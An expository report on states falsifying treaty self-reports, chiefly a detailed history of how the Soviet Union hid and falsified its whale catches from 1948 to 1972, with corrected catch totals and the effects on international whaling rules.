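# False self-reporting by states under international agreements: whaling, weapons and AI declarations

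## How states report on themselves, and what counts as falsification

Many international agreements depend on what each member state reports about its own conduct, such as the number of whales its ships killed or the weight of plutonium in its stores. States make these self-reports, or declarations, to a treaty body (the organisation or committee that administers an agreement) or to the other parties. Governments have sometimes lied in them on a large scale. The Soviet Union hid much of its whale catch for decades and denied having a biological weapons programme. Iraq, North Korea and Syria gave international inspectors false or incomplete accounts of their weapons. Any agreement between rival states about artificial intelligence (AI) would probably rely on declarations too, at least at first, so it matters how the older ones went wrong.

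### Why agreements rely on self-reports

Self-reporting takes few resources, because the government that licenses the ships or runs the laboratories already holds most of the figures, and a treaty body needs little more than a form and someone to file the answers. Governments also accept it readily. A state that would never let foreign officials into its prisons or arms factories will usually agree to report on them in writing once a year.

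The remaining reason is that outsiders often cannot see the activity. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, starts from the problem that once a state has signed, it may gain by shirking while the others keep their word, and it knows far more about its own behaviour than they do. The size of this gap in knowledge depends on the activity. Koremenos and Raustiala (2010), in *Information & International Agreements*, place activities on a scale from most to least visible. Everyone notices a nuclear test above ground, firms notice the trade barriers they run into, and almost nobody would come across a secret chemical weapons plant in ordinary life.

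Koremenos and Raustiala also counted, using trained coders to read 235 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Of these, 134 set up some system for monitoring compliance, and 76 of the 134 provide for collecting data on it. In 53 of those 76, the member states supply the data about themselves. The text names nobody to verify these self-reports in three quarters of the economic and human rights agreements that use them, and in a third of the security agreements that do, which works out to about 31 of the 53. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its coders read only treaty texts, so some of the 31 may get more scrutiny in practice.

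### Who checks a report, and who reads it

Verification means checking a declaration against evidence that the declaring state does not control. Agreements differ in how much of this evidence they provide, and three arrangements account for most cases.

Nobody is responsible for checking whether the answers are true in the yearly information forms that states exchange under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The parties agreed to exchange these forms, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), starting in 1987. According to the *BioWeapons Report 2004* by the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a non-governmental network, states send the forms to the UN's disarmament department by 15 April, and officials there collate them and pass them on.

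Other reports can be checked against outside evidence. If a government declares that it has carried out no underground nuclear test, seismometers in other countries can show that it has. Arms control negotiators call such instruments, together with a state's own satellites and other intelligence, national technical means. Trade documents can also serve as a check. Under the International Coffee Agreement, as Koremenos and Raustiala describe it, importing countries demand a certificate of origin with each shipment and forward the information to the International Coffee Organization, which therefore does not have to rely on an exporter's own report of what it sold. Such checks work only where the activity leaves evidence that someone else can collect.

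Inspectors check a smaller group of reports. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges states without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each state declares what it has, and the agency's inspectors visit to measure it. Koremenos and Raustiala's sample includes 76 agreements that provide for compliance data. Among these, 83 per cent of security agreements use on-site inspection, compared with 41 per cent of environmental agreements, 16 per cent of human rights agreements and no economic agreements. Koremenos and Raustiala suspect that cost limits inspection in environmental agreements and that sovereignty limits it in human rights agreements.

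Reports differ in who can read them as well as in who checks them. States send their nuclear inventories only to the IAEA, which keeps them confidential, so its inspectors check the figures closely but outside experts cannot. BWC forms circulate among all the parties. Under guidelines sent to the IAEA in 1997, some states publish annual figures for their unirradiated civil plutonium, with estimates of how much more is in their spent reactor fuel. Anyone who knows how long the reactors ran can try to check those estimates.

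Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, give a reason to doubt that publication is always better. States often know about other states' violations but keep quiet, because speaking up would reveal how their intelligence services found out or would expose commercial secrets. A treaty body that can keep such information confidential may receive evidence that an open one never would. Publicity also brings in evidence. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, studied self-reports under the UN Convention against Torture and pointed to the civil society groups that mobilize around each review to collect and spread alternative information, and to the press coverage that follows.

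### What falsification is

In this report, falsification means a self-report that the state, or officials acting for it, know to be untrue or know to leave out required information. Officials can omit an item, give a false figure, or put a true figure in a false category, as when a whaling fleet reports the right number of animals but changes their sex. They can also keep an entire site off the list. An undeclared site is in a sense a large omission, but it deserves its own name because inspectors cannot visit a place nobody has told them about. Soviet whaling officials combined several of these forms. According to *Too Much Is Never Enough*, by Ivashchenko and Clapham, they understated total catches, altered the sex and length of the animals, and occasionally overstated the catch of a species they were allowed to hunt.

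Falsification requires knowledge, which is the hardest part of the definition to establish from outside. BWPP listed sensitive biodefence projects that the United States had left off its CBM forms, including one that built a biological weapons plant from commercially available parts. The omission is documented, but it does not show whether the officials who filled in the forms knew of the projects and believed that the forms covered them, as falsification would require.

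The most common innocent explanation for an inaccurate report is honest error, such as a scale that has drifted out of calibration or a clerk who copied the wrong column. Such mistakes tend to include both overstatements and understatements, and a government that learns of one normally has no reason to resist correcting it. Honest error becomes a less plausible explanation when every mistake in a long series favours the state that made it.

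Failure to report is a breach of duty, but it is not falsification, because the other states know that they lack the information. The United Kingdom sent no CBM form in 2001, which BWPP attributed to a possible administrative oversight. In a usual year fewer than a third of the parties filed anything, and by 2003 almost half had never filed. The CBM system also has a short form for states with nothing to declare or nothing new to add. A government running a secret laboratory falsifies its report if it signs that form, but not if it files nothing.

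A harder case is when an honest government passes on false data. The managers of a country's mines might understate their output to escape a tax, and the ministry might then add up the figures and send the total abroad in good faith. The report is wrong, but nobody who speaks for the state has lied. It is sensible to call a report falsified only if the people who prepare or approve it for the treaty body know it is false. This rule can be hard to apply, because a ministry may suspect its managers and avoid asking, and any government caught in a lie can try to blame a subordinate.

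### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it contains everything the state should have declared. It can be correct but far from complete. Suppose an agreement requires each party to list every plant and storage site that handles a certain chemical, with the quantities that moved in and out during the year. Norland, an invented state, files a list with ten entries.

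| Line | Entry | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aldmere plant: stock on 1 January | 120 |
| 2 | Aldmere plant: produced | 400 |
| 3 | Aldmere plant: sent to Port Bray store | 350 |
| 4 | Aldmere plant: lost as waste | 20 |
| 5 | Aldmere plant: stock on 31 December | 150 |
| 6 | Port Bray store: stock on 1 January | 80 |
| 7 | Port Bray store: received from Aldmere | 350 |
| 8 | Port Bray store: sold to domestic factories | 300 |
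| 9 | Port Bray store: exported | 60 |
| 10 | Port Bray store: stock on 31 December | 70 |

All ten figures are right. Aldmere started with 120 tonnes, made 400, sent away 350 and lost 20, which leaves 150. Port Bray started with 80, took in 350 and let go of 360, which leaves 70. Inspectors call this comparison of what came in, what went out and what remains a material balance. Both accounts balance, and an inspector could weigh every drum at both sites without finding a discrepancy.

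Norland also has a plant at Culver, which made 90 tonnes for the army that year, but the declaration does not list it. Because the agreement covers every plant, this omission makes the declaration false even though every entry in it is true. If the officials who signed it knew about Culver, it is also a falsification.

More inspection at Aldmere and Port Bray would not help, because no records there mention Culver, but evidence from elsewhere might. If a tonne of the chemical takes a tonne of raw material, and foreign suppliers sold Norland 490 tonnes of that material in a year when it declared an output of 400 tonnes, the other 90 need explaining. The discrepancy would not by itself prove the declaration false, since the material may be sitting unused in a warehouse. And if Norland mines its own raw material, the foreign suppliers' records will not reveal a discrepancy.

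Nuclear inspectors had to learn to check the correctness and the completeness of a state's declaration as separate tasks. IAEA training material links correctness to the assurance that no state has diverted declared nuclear material, and completeness to the assurance that no undeclared material exists. For its first two decades of NPT inspections, the agency concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. It began looking at each state's nuclear activity as a whole only in the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities had come to light in some states.

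Completeness remains much harder to establish, because it is a claim that something does not exist. The IAEA says in its safeguards glossary that it cannot give absolute assurance and aims for credible assurance. Its fullest verdict, called the broader conclusion, is that it has found no sign of diversion, misuse of declared facilities or undeclared activity. At the end of 2022 the agency had reached that verdict for 74 countries, according to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). It draws no conclusion about states that still have an old simplified protocol, because that text too severely limits what it can find out. Fifteen states were in that position in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

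### What scholars expected of self-reporting

The modern literature begins with the political scientist Robert Keohane, who argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states cooperate more readily when institutions reduce the differences in what they know. He had less to say about where the information comes from. Scholars now call the source an information system. *Information gaps, information systems and the WTO's trade policy review mechanism* (Ghosh, 2008) defines this as the institutions, actors and procedures that collect, analyse and spread information about what members do and how well the regime works.

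The subject's basic vocabulary comes from Ronald Mitchell's *Sources of transparency* (1998). In Koremenos and Raustiala's summary, Mitchell separated self-reporting from "other-reporting", in which somebody else describes the state's behaviour, and from "problem-reporting", which covers the condition the agreement is meant to improve, such as the amount of oil in the sea rather than the amount captains admit to dumping. According to Mitchell, how much a regime learns depends on both the demand for information and its supply, and the supply depends on what the people who hold the information stand to gain or lose by giving it up. This is a particular problem for self-reports, since the state with the most to hide has the least reason to supply the truth. *Transparency for governance* (Mitchell, 2011) distinguishes disclosure, which informs the public about an actor's behaviour, from education,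 which informs the actor about itself. A reporting duty can do both. A ministry that has to count its stocks for a treaty body may find out for the first time what it owns, whether or not anybody checks the form.

Abram and Antonia Handler Chayes were more hopeful in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), which treated compliance as a matter of management. They argued that states mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that when they fall short the usual causes are vague wording and a lack of money or skilled staff. On this view, reporting brings difficulties into the open so that others can help. This explains the missing CBM forms fairly well, but it is much less useful for dealing with a competent ministry that fills in every box and lies. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in 1996 that high rates of compliance may only show that states prefer agreements that require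 what they would have done anyway. If so, a good record of honest reporting under undemanding agreements is weak evidence about demanding ones, where a state can gain by cheating.

The negotiators who write treaties seem to share some of this unease. In Koremenos and Raustiala's statistical model, an agreement has a 44 per cent chance of including monitoring provisions when the parties can easily see what the others are doing, and a 92 per cent chance when they cannot, provided that no other obstacle to cooperation is present. Their data count plain self-reporting as monitoring, however, so part of the response to the fear of cheating has been to have the states that might cheat report on themselves. The lawyer Kenneth Abbott called such clauses "assurance provisions" and accepted that states would often want outside evidence as well. Dai argues that states pay for such evidence when cheating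 harms people whose interests governments represent and who cannot detect it themselves, which is why she doubts that a regime can simply copy the NPT's inspections.

Only exposed falsifications can be studied, which limits the evidence for all of these expectations. Lessons drawn from the exposed cases therefore lean towards lies that left records, attracted inspectors or lasted longer than the government that told them, and the number that went undetected is unknown.

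## How the Soviet Union falsified its whale catches, 1948 to 1972

The Soviet Union signed the international whaling convention in 1946, but from 1948 its ships broke the rules on a huge scale, and Soviet officials sent false catch figures abroad to hide it. Outsiders learned how much was missing from the record only after Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, spoke out in 1993. Researchers can trace the falsification by fleet and season because the whalers recorded their real catches as well as the ones they reported.

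Soviet whaling began in 1933, when the Aleut, a converted American cargo ship, started hunting in the North Pacific with three catchers, the boats that chase and harpoon whales for a factory ship to process. In 1946 the government sent a second factory ship, the Slava, taken from Germany as a war reparation, to the Antarctic. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reports that Norwegians sailed on the Slava for its first two seasons and that the illegal catches began only in the third. This fits the humpback counts in *Catches of Humpback Whales, Megaptera novaeangliae, by the Soviet Union* (Clapham, Mikhalev and colleagues, 2009), which lists one humpback for 1946–47, none for 1947–48 and 112 for 1948–49, when the rules forbade factory ships to take any humpbacks in the Antarctic. Between 1959 and 1963 the government added five more factory ships, including the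 Sovetskaya Ukraina and the Sovetskaya Rossiya, the two largest ever built.

### What whalers had to report

The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) has a Schedule of detailed rules that the International Whaling Commission (IWC) can amend. Article VII of the convention required each government to send its whaling data promptly to the International Bureau for Whaling Statistics at Sandefjord in Norway. For each factory ship and land station, governments had to report the number of whales of each species taken, lost and processed, and the amounts of oil, meal and other products. For each whale, they had to report the species, sex and length, the date and approximate position of the kill, and the length and sex of any foetus. The whaling nations' 1937 agreement, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium, had already required them to send the Bureau much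 the same data.

The convention required the IWC to publish reports of its activities. It allowed the IWC to publish whaling statistics, alone or with the Bureau, but did not require it to publish the record of each whale. Outsiders saw the national totals but had nothing to compare them with. The historians Tønnessen and Johnsen, for example, used the Soviet figures in a study of whaling economics published in 1982.

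Under the Schedule, crews were supposed to verify the numbers and the details of each whale at the time of the tally, and every factory ship had to carry at least two inspectors so that one could be on duty around the clock. But the government that owned the ship appointed and paid the inspectors. It also reported to the IWC which breaches the inspectors had found and how it had punished those breaches, and nobody outside its control checked the tallies or the reports.

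For the Antarctic the Schedule also set a limit on the total catch of baleen whales, the group that filters food through plates in the mouth and includes blue, fin, humpback and sei whales. (Sperm whales have teeth, and the limit did not cover them.) It counted the catch in Blue Whale Units, a measure that whaling nations had introduced in 1931 to hold down the supply of whale oil. One unit stood for the whales that yield about as much oil as one blue whale:

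1 Blue Whale Unit = 1 blue whale = 2 fin whales = 2.5 humpbacks = 6 sei whales

The limit was 16,000 units a season, the figure that the *Protocol To The International Agreement For The Regulation Of Whaling* had already set for 1946–47. Whalers could fill it with any mixture of the permitted species, so a rare species had no limit of its own. Each government had to report its running total within two days of the end of each week. The IWC, or a body acting for it, used these totals to work out when the fleets would reach the limit and announced a closing date for everyone. If one government understated its total, the season stayed open longer than it should have.

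The drafters also saw that pay might tempt crews to kill protected whales, so Article IX forbade bonuses to the gunners and crews of whale catchers for those whales.

### Targets, bonuses and telegrams

The State Planning Committee, known as Gosplan, set production targets for every Soviet industry, and each whaling fleet had five-year, annual and monthly targets. According to Ivashchenko and colleagues, workers who met the target received a bonus of 25 per cent of their salary, and those who beat it by a fifth received 60 per cent. Salaries on one fleet in 1964 averaged about 300 roubles a month before bonuses, so the average worker earned about 75 roubles extra for meeting the monthly target and about 180 for beating it by a fifth. Captains whose ships fell short risked demotion, and poorly rated workers did not sail again the next season.

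The following year's target then rose, usually to about what the fleet had just achieved. The ministry gave the Sovetskaya Rossiya a target of 128,500 tons for 1961–62, and she produced 141,938.6. For 1962–63 it set 138,150 tons, and she produced 153,985.4. A crew that earned its bonus one year therefore had to kill almost as many whales the next year just to meet its target, and more to beat it. Crews added to these targets by pledging extra output for anniversaries. The Slava's crew once promised Stalin about 500 tons of whale oil beyond their plan.

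The targets also measured gross output, the weight of the whales caught, even though whalers threw much of each carcass away. The ministry managed whaling together with fishing, where the catch weighs about as much as the product, and used the same measure for both. Crews could not weigh a whale at sea, so they used a table to estimate its weight from its length, and a rotten whale counted as much as a fresh one of the same length. When carcasses piled up behind the ship, crews sometimes measured a whale and pushed it back overboard whole.

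By the mid-1960s, Soviet fleets in the North Pacific could no longer meet their plan targets with legal catches alone. Inspectors on the Dalniy Vostok reported that the fleet killed 6,006 whales in 1966, 4,391 of them (73 per cent) in violation of the rules, and still missed its target. They wrote that the fleet had allowed all of these violations in order to meet the plan.

The inspectors were poorly placed to stop the falsification. They worked for the ministry that ran the fleets and received all the same bonuses as the whalers. In 1967 the inspectors on the Dalniy Vostok described their main task as helping to fulfil the plan and reducing the number of violations. Alexei Solyanik, the most successful and most feared fleet commander, had his son Gennady as a whaling inspector, according to Clapham and Ivashchenko's *A Whale of a Deception* (2009).

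Some inspectors tried to enforce the rules. Ivashchenko and Clapham quote from the inspectors' report on the Dalniy Vostok's 1968 season. The season began with strict penalties for violators, yet illegal whales made up 44.5 per cent of output and the fleet reached only 57.9 per cent of its monthly target. The inspectors banned the hunting of undersized sperm whales, found few others to hunt, and asked Moscow several times what to do. Sergey Studenetskiy, a vice-minister of fisheries, replied with a coded telegram suggesting that inspectors and captains together do whatever the "unconditional fulfillment of the plan target" required. By 23 May the fleet had started what the inspectors called a large-scale extermination of undersized whales.

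Later in the season two more telegrams arrived at the same time. In one, Vladimir Kamentsev, the first vice-minister, objected to the illegal catches. In the other, two officials, Drozdov and Kogan, suggested adding 12,000 tons to the plan. The inspectors acted on Kamentsev's telegram and threatened the captains, who then avoided nursing females, and the fleet caught nothing for three days. By October it was hunting in the sperm whales' main breeding area, and the inspectors reported that no fine or reprimand could slow the killing of nursing females. Ivashchenko and Clapham do not know why officials like Kamentsev occasionally defended the rules, but in every conflict they found, the plan took priority.

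The fines were small. An inspector on another fleet, the Vladivostok, listed 869 illegal whales in 1968. The ministry imposed 91 fines on 21 people, totalling 1,540 roubles. That was about 73 roubles per person, or a week's pay at the 1964 average. The inspectors also seem to have overlooked whole classes of violation. In 1967 the Dalniy Vostok fleet killed 132 right whales, a species the convention had protected from the start, and inspectors fined somebody for only one of them.

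The orders came from the top of the fisheries ministry. Yuri Mikhalev, a biologist who joined the Sovetskaya Ukraina in 1964, complained to the authorities with several colleagues, and they stopped his pay for eight months. He kept writing until Alexander Ishkov, the minister, summoned the group to Moscow. Ishkov said he would end the whaling the next day if they could tell him what to put in the five-year plan instead. When Mikhalev said there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, Ishkov replied, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job!" This account relies on Mikhalev's memory, but it agrees with the telegrams. Ishkov, who was responsible for the whaling targets, also served for a time as the Soviet commissioner to the IWC, which relied on Soviet catch figures.

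Former whalers and scientists told Ivashchenko and Clapham about two versions of the standard justification given to those aboard who asked questions. One was that the Soviet Union had come late to whaling, after Norway, Britain and the United States had killed most of the whales, so its catches could do little harm. The other was that every whaling nation cheated, and that any whale a Soviet ship spared would only make a profit for some capitalist. When Mikhalev raised the matter, the commissar, the political officer on board, told him that the Japanese, the Norwegians and everyone else were breaking the rules.

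There was some truth in the claim that other countries cheated too. Japanese coastal stations misreported their catches of sperm and Bryde's whales until at least 1987. But Ivashchenko and colleagues know of no evidence that any other country cheated on the Soviet scale or that its highest officials planned the cheating. The argument that the Soviet share was small was even weaker, because the Soviet fleets took much of their catch within a few years, from populations that other whalers had already depleted. Sailors had no way to check either claim, since foreign catch figures and independent news were hard to get in the Soviet Union.

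### From the true log to the false return

The crews first recorded their catches accurately. For each whale, the catcher's crew filled in one side of a form called a whale passport with the species and the time and place of the kill. When the carcass reached the factory ship, a scientist measured it and filled in the other side, including the sex, the length, and any milk or foetus. A seaman then entered the main facts in a journal. Clapham and Ivashchenko describe this as a second, secret log, kept alongside the official one that went to the IWC. The ministry had practical reasons to want accurate figures, since it paid bonuses and planned the next season based on real output.

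Falsifying the catch data was routine work. Each factory ship carried an officer called the Engineer of Whaling, who plotted where the catcher boats were and where they had killed whales. Every day or every week, he and the inspector "cleaned" the data. They deleted protected species, calves, nursing females, animals well below the minimum length, and otherwise legal whales killed in a closed area or out of season. They replaced some of these with fin, sei or minke whales, which the fleet was usually allowed to catch. At the end of the voyage they went through the data again, sometimes with the fleet's scientists, and left in a few minor violations to make the report look realistic.

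The ministry received these figures, adjusted them so that the fleets' combined total stayed within the Soviet quota, and sent the result to the Bureau. Dmitriy Tormosov, a former inspector, remembered fleets sometimes sending false data directly to the Bureau. Ivashchenko and colleagues think this less likely, because only an office in Moscow could have made the fleets' totals add up. In either case, the returns were falsified, because the people who prepared them knew they were false.

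The simplest method was to leave whales out of the reports, but a fleet with a hold full of oil had to account for it. One way was to record whales as a different species. Inspectors on the Dalniy Vostok complained in 1967 that undersized fin whales were being recorded as legal sei whales, protected blue whales as fin whales, and one right whale as two humpbacks. The first whale Mikhalev saw on deck was a Bryde's whale from the Gulf of Aden, which he recognised by the three ridges on its head. The senior biologist entered it as a sei whale on the commissar's orders. The original Schedule's definition of "sei whale" included Bryde's whale, so the entry was barely false about the species, but it concealed where the whale was caught. Bryde's whales live only in warm water, and the fleet was supposed to be hunting only in the Antarctic.

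Falsifiers had to be more careful with lengths. If a whale was slightly under the length limit, they recorded it as half a metre or a metre longer. That raised its weight in the conversion table, so they understated the lengths of some large whales to bring the season's total weight back down. The reported lengths therefore showed no whales under the limit, a spike just above it, and too few in the next size class. The falsifiers left the other measurements unchanged, so a whale with a false length could still be listed with the true measurements of a smaller animal. They also reported female sperm whales as males.

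Soviet fleets also reported whales they had not killed. The Antarctic fleets declared 52,931 fin whales but killed 44,960. Ivashchenko and colleagues explain the surplus as a way to hide the oil and meat from illegally caught species. The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey has suggested that Soviet officials may also have inflated the catch of legal species to make the Bureau close the season early and send the other fleets home. Ivashchenko and Clapham briefly checked the catch data and found too little over-reporting for that to work, but they did not test the idea fully.

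The falsification extended to records that only Soviet officials would read. For 1968, the scientists and inspectors on the Vladivostok listed bowhead whales, which commercial whalers could not legally take, along with 182 fin whales and 37 sei whales. The secret production report for that season lists no bowheads but has 260 fin whales and 106 sei whales. Nobody has explained why a fleet would mislead its own ministry about something the ministry already knew. The false entries show that a record's secrecy does not guarantee its accuracy.

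Soviet officials also gave the IWC false accounts of how their whalers hunted. At the IWC's 1958 meeting, the Soviet side reported fewer undersized whales than the year before and said this was because having more catcher boats let gunners choose their targets more carefully. A secret industry report shows that the Slava's whalers spent months of that season killing humpbacks of any age or size in the Antarctic, including calves.

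The state worked hard to keep the true catch figures secret. It classified the data, and even doctoral theses that used them. Research institutes had to burn the whale passports after a few months. On the voyage home, officers told the crew how to answer anyone who asked about the catch. Alfred Berzin, who headed the marine mammal laboratory in Vladivostok, says in his memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008), that he condemned the illegal whaling in reports and at meetings, and that every one of those documents was stamped "secret". He writes that he also served as the regional censors' expert on whaling and did his best to prevent leaks.

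### The corrected totals

Once scientists had the true logs, they could compare them with the returns. The table gives the totals that Ivashchenko and Clapham published in 2014. The Antarctic columns cover 1946 to 1986 and include some whales that the fleets killed on the voyage south. The North Pacific columns cover 1948 to 1979.

| Species | Antarctic: reported | Antarctic: killed | North Pacific: reported | North Pacific: killed |
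|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (with pygmy blue) | 3,651 | 13,035 | 858 | 1,621 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 15,445 | 14,167 |
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 4,680 | 7,334 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 | 686 | 689 |
| Bryde's | 19 | 1,468 | 3,517 | 3,466 |
| Right | 4 | 3,368 | 11 | 681 |
| Bowhead | none | none | 0 | 145 |
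| Gray | none | none | 1 | 149 |
| Other | 1,539 | 1,405 | 549 | 547 |
| Total | 185,768 | 338,336 | 169,615 | 194,177 |

In the Antarctic, Soviet officials reported about one in every eighteen humpbacks killed and four of 3,368 right whales. In the North Pacific, most of the unreported whales were sperm whales. The Antarctic figures also cover years after 1972, when international observers came aboard, and some of the unreported minke whales were killed in those years.

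The actual and reported catches differ by 177,130 whales worldwide, but that figure understates the extent of the falsification, because invented fin and sei whales offset some of the unreported kills. Comparing the catches species by species gives about 190,000 whales killed but not reported and about 13,000 reported but not killed. These numbers leave out whales reported with the wrong sex, length or position.

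Published estimates of the gap differ. Clapham and Ivashchenko wrote in 2009 that the Soviet Union had probably killed more than 200,000 whales beyond those it reported. In 2011, with a much fuller count for the Antarctic but only a provisional 30,000 or so for the North Pacific, they and Brownell put the gap at about 180,000. The North Pacific estimate came down after researchers found more industry reports. The southern estimate had meanwhile risen. Papers from around 2000 put the hidden catch in the whole Southern Hemisphere at almost 100,000, well below the 152,568 for the Antarctic fleets in the table.

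The remaining disagreement is mostly about sperm whales in the North Pacific, where the true logs for some years are missing. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* gives a documented minimum of 190,183 whales, or 195,783 with an estimate for the missing years. The table allows a smaller 4,000 sperm whales for three years and arrives at 194,177. Ivashchenko and Clapham use the higher figure in their paper's abstract, which makes the worldwide gap 178,726, and the table's figure in the body, which makes it 177,130. Ten whales of the difference come from the Antarctic, where the total reported appears as both 185,778 and 185,768, the sum of the species figures. Counting only whales on record gives a gap of about 173,000, so the published totals since 2014 lie within roughly 3 per cent of one another.

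Catch figures for individual fleets and seasons are less certain than the totals. Clapham and colleagues had to combine two sources that sometimes disagreed, a 1995 volume of Soviet catch data and later papers by Soviet biologists. Some of the volume's summary tables omitted whales not assigned to an area, and others seem to contain addition errors. For the Sovetskaya Rossiya's 1961–62 season, Clapham and colleagues give 1,688 humpbacks, while the fleet's own production report gives 2,176.

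### One season in Blue Whale Units

In the 1966–67 season, the quota meant little to the fleets. The convention did not allow the IWC to divide the catch between countries, so the whaling nations agreed among themselves how to split that season's 3,500 Blue Whale Units. Japan received 1,633 for four fleets, Norway 800 for two, and the Soviet Union 1,067 for three.

According to its production report, the Sovetskaya Rossiya killed 7,373 whales. Of these, 3,487 were sperm whales, which did not count towards the quota. The other 3,886 were baleen whales, which came to 1,017.8 units, or 95 per cent of the quota the ship shared with the Sovetskaya Ukraina and the Yuriy Dolgorukiy. That left the other two ships 49.2 units, enough for 98 fin whales between them over a whole season.

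Nobody has published the other two fleets' catch in units, but adding just their humpbacks to the Sovetskaya Rossiya's 1,017.8 units is enough to show that the Soviet Union broke the limit. Clapham and colleagues list 487 humpbacks for the Sovetskaya Ukraina and 360 for the Yuriy Dolgorukiy. The Sovetskaya Ukraina's whalers killed 238 of theirs in the Arabian Sea on the way south, outside the area the limit covered. The other 609 equal 243.6 units, at 2.5 humpbacks to the unit. That brings the total to 1,261.4 units, 18 per cent over the quota, without counting those two fleets' fin, sei or blue whales. The Sovetskaya Rossiya may also have caught some of its whales too far north to count, but these would have to come to at least about 190 units to bring the total under the limit. The IWC had in any case banned the killing of humpbacks throughout the Southern Hemisphere in 1963.

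Soviet officials reported that the Sovetskaya Ukraina had taken 2,727 whales that season, all of legal species, but it had actually taken 5,127. The three fleets together hid 7,723 whales. The Sovetskaya Rossiya exceeded its plan by 36.4 per cent. If the plan assumed the same mixture of whales as the fleet actually caught, meeting it would have used about 70 per cent of the three fleets' quota, so whoever set the target must have expected the Soviet Union to exceed its share.

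By the same conversion, Soviet officials reported about 36,700 units of blue, fin, humpback and sei whales from the Antarctic fleets over the whole period. The fleets killed about 64,900 units.

### What the false figures did to the rules

The killing did most of the damage, but the false data did further harm because other people based decisions on it. Soviet fleets killed more than 25,000 humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand in the two seasons 1959–60 and 1960–61, but Soviet officials reported only 2,710 from the whole Southern Ocean over nearly three decades. Australian shore stations hunted the same population as it migrated along the coast, under quotas that did not account for the hidden catch. The station at Tangalooma in Queensland filled its quota of 660 in 1960. In 1962 it caught 68 out of a quota of 600, and Norfolk Island caught 4 out of 170. New Zealand's catch fell from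 361 in 1960 to 32 in 1962, and the stations closed for lack of whales.

Scholars who relied on the false figures also made errors. Tønnessen and Johnsen calculated from the reported catches that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it. Ivashchenko and Clapham reject the comparison, partly because a state industry run to meet production targets did not have to cover its costs, and partly because the fleets were catching far more whales than the historians knew. Secret reports from the 1960s suggest that the big new fleets were making a profit, at least by Soviet accounting.

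False reports did the most direct harm in the North Pacific, where they led the IWC to weaken a rule protecting female sperm whales. Females are much smaller than males, and the rule set a minimum length to keep whalers off them. The minimum was 35 feet in the 1946 Schedule and 38 feet (11.6 metres) by the 1960s. Few females grow that long, so the Soviet fleets could hunt them in numbers only by breaking the rule, and they did so on a vast scale as the baleen whales ran out. Their sperm whale catch in the North Pacific rose from 3,269 in 1961 to 15,205 in 1966. In a secret report on the 1967 season, Soviet biologists wrote that the groups the fleets hunted were mainly female, sometimes up to 95 per cent, and that undersized whales made up 72 per cent of the Dalniy Vostok's catch and 86 per cent of the Vladivostok's.

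The returns showed nearly the opposite, a large catch of males with very few females. Japanese whalers were misreporting their catches in a similar way on a smaller scale. Members of the IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males and that the females could bear more hunting. To shift hunting towards females, they lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres, which made it legal to hunt the females when whalers had already severely depleted them. The falsifiers were probably only trying to make an illegal catch look legal, and there is no sign that they wanted the rules changed, but the new limit legalised part of what they were already doing. It also encouraged every other nation whaling in the North Pacific to kill the females that the stock needed to recover.

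## How the false whaling figures were suspected, tolerated and proved, 1954 to 2016

Other whaling nations suspected the Soviet Union of cheating from the early 1950s. By the mid-1960s scientists had enough evidence to justify an investigation, but the IWC never held one. Its members argued for seventeen years about putting foreign observers on factory ships. The true figures survived because a few biologists had kept them, and they came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

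### What other whalers noticed

The first suspicions came from whalers who saw Soviet crews killing whales out of season. The British whaler H. K. Salvesen tried to persuade others to boycott the IWC's meeting in Moscow in protest, but failed, according to the historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey, whose work Ivashchenko and Clapham draw on. Ivashchenko and Clapham date the meeting to 1954, but they list it in their references as the seventh annual meeting, and since the meetings began in 1949, it probably took place in 1955. The Soviet Union had only one factory ship in the Antarctic at the time and was hiding far fewer whales than it did later. Ivashchenko and Clapham think some of the suspicion may have been general distrust of the Soviet Union.

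The sightings continued as more Soviet fleets went south. Sidney Holt, a scientist who advised the IWC in the early 1960s, remembered many comments, in committee and in the corridors, about Soviet factory ships working before the season opened, after it closed, or in temperate waters. Few of these comments reached the IWC's final reports, though some survive in unpublished committee papers. The Soviets said the fleets stopped in the tropics to train harpooners.

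A sighting like this was good evidence of what one fleet was doing on one day, but it did not show how many whales were missing from the returns, and much of the hunting took place where no rival could see it. Clapham and Ivashchenko believe that only some local fishermen noticed the Sovetskaya Ukraina fleet when it hunted humpbacks in the Arabian Sea in November 1966.

The number of Soviet fleets was another clue. In 1958 the Soviet delegation announced a large expansion in the Antarctic. The other whaling countries offered the Soviet Union 20 per cent of the total catch if it added no more than three fleets in seven years, and it accepted. It promised to take no more than 3,000 Blue Whale Units a year for the three seasons from 1959–60, while its Antarctic fleets increased from two to four. Ivashchenko and Clapham say two fleets could easily have caught that much, and find it curious that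 nobody raised the matter officially at the IWC.

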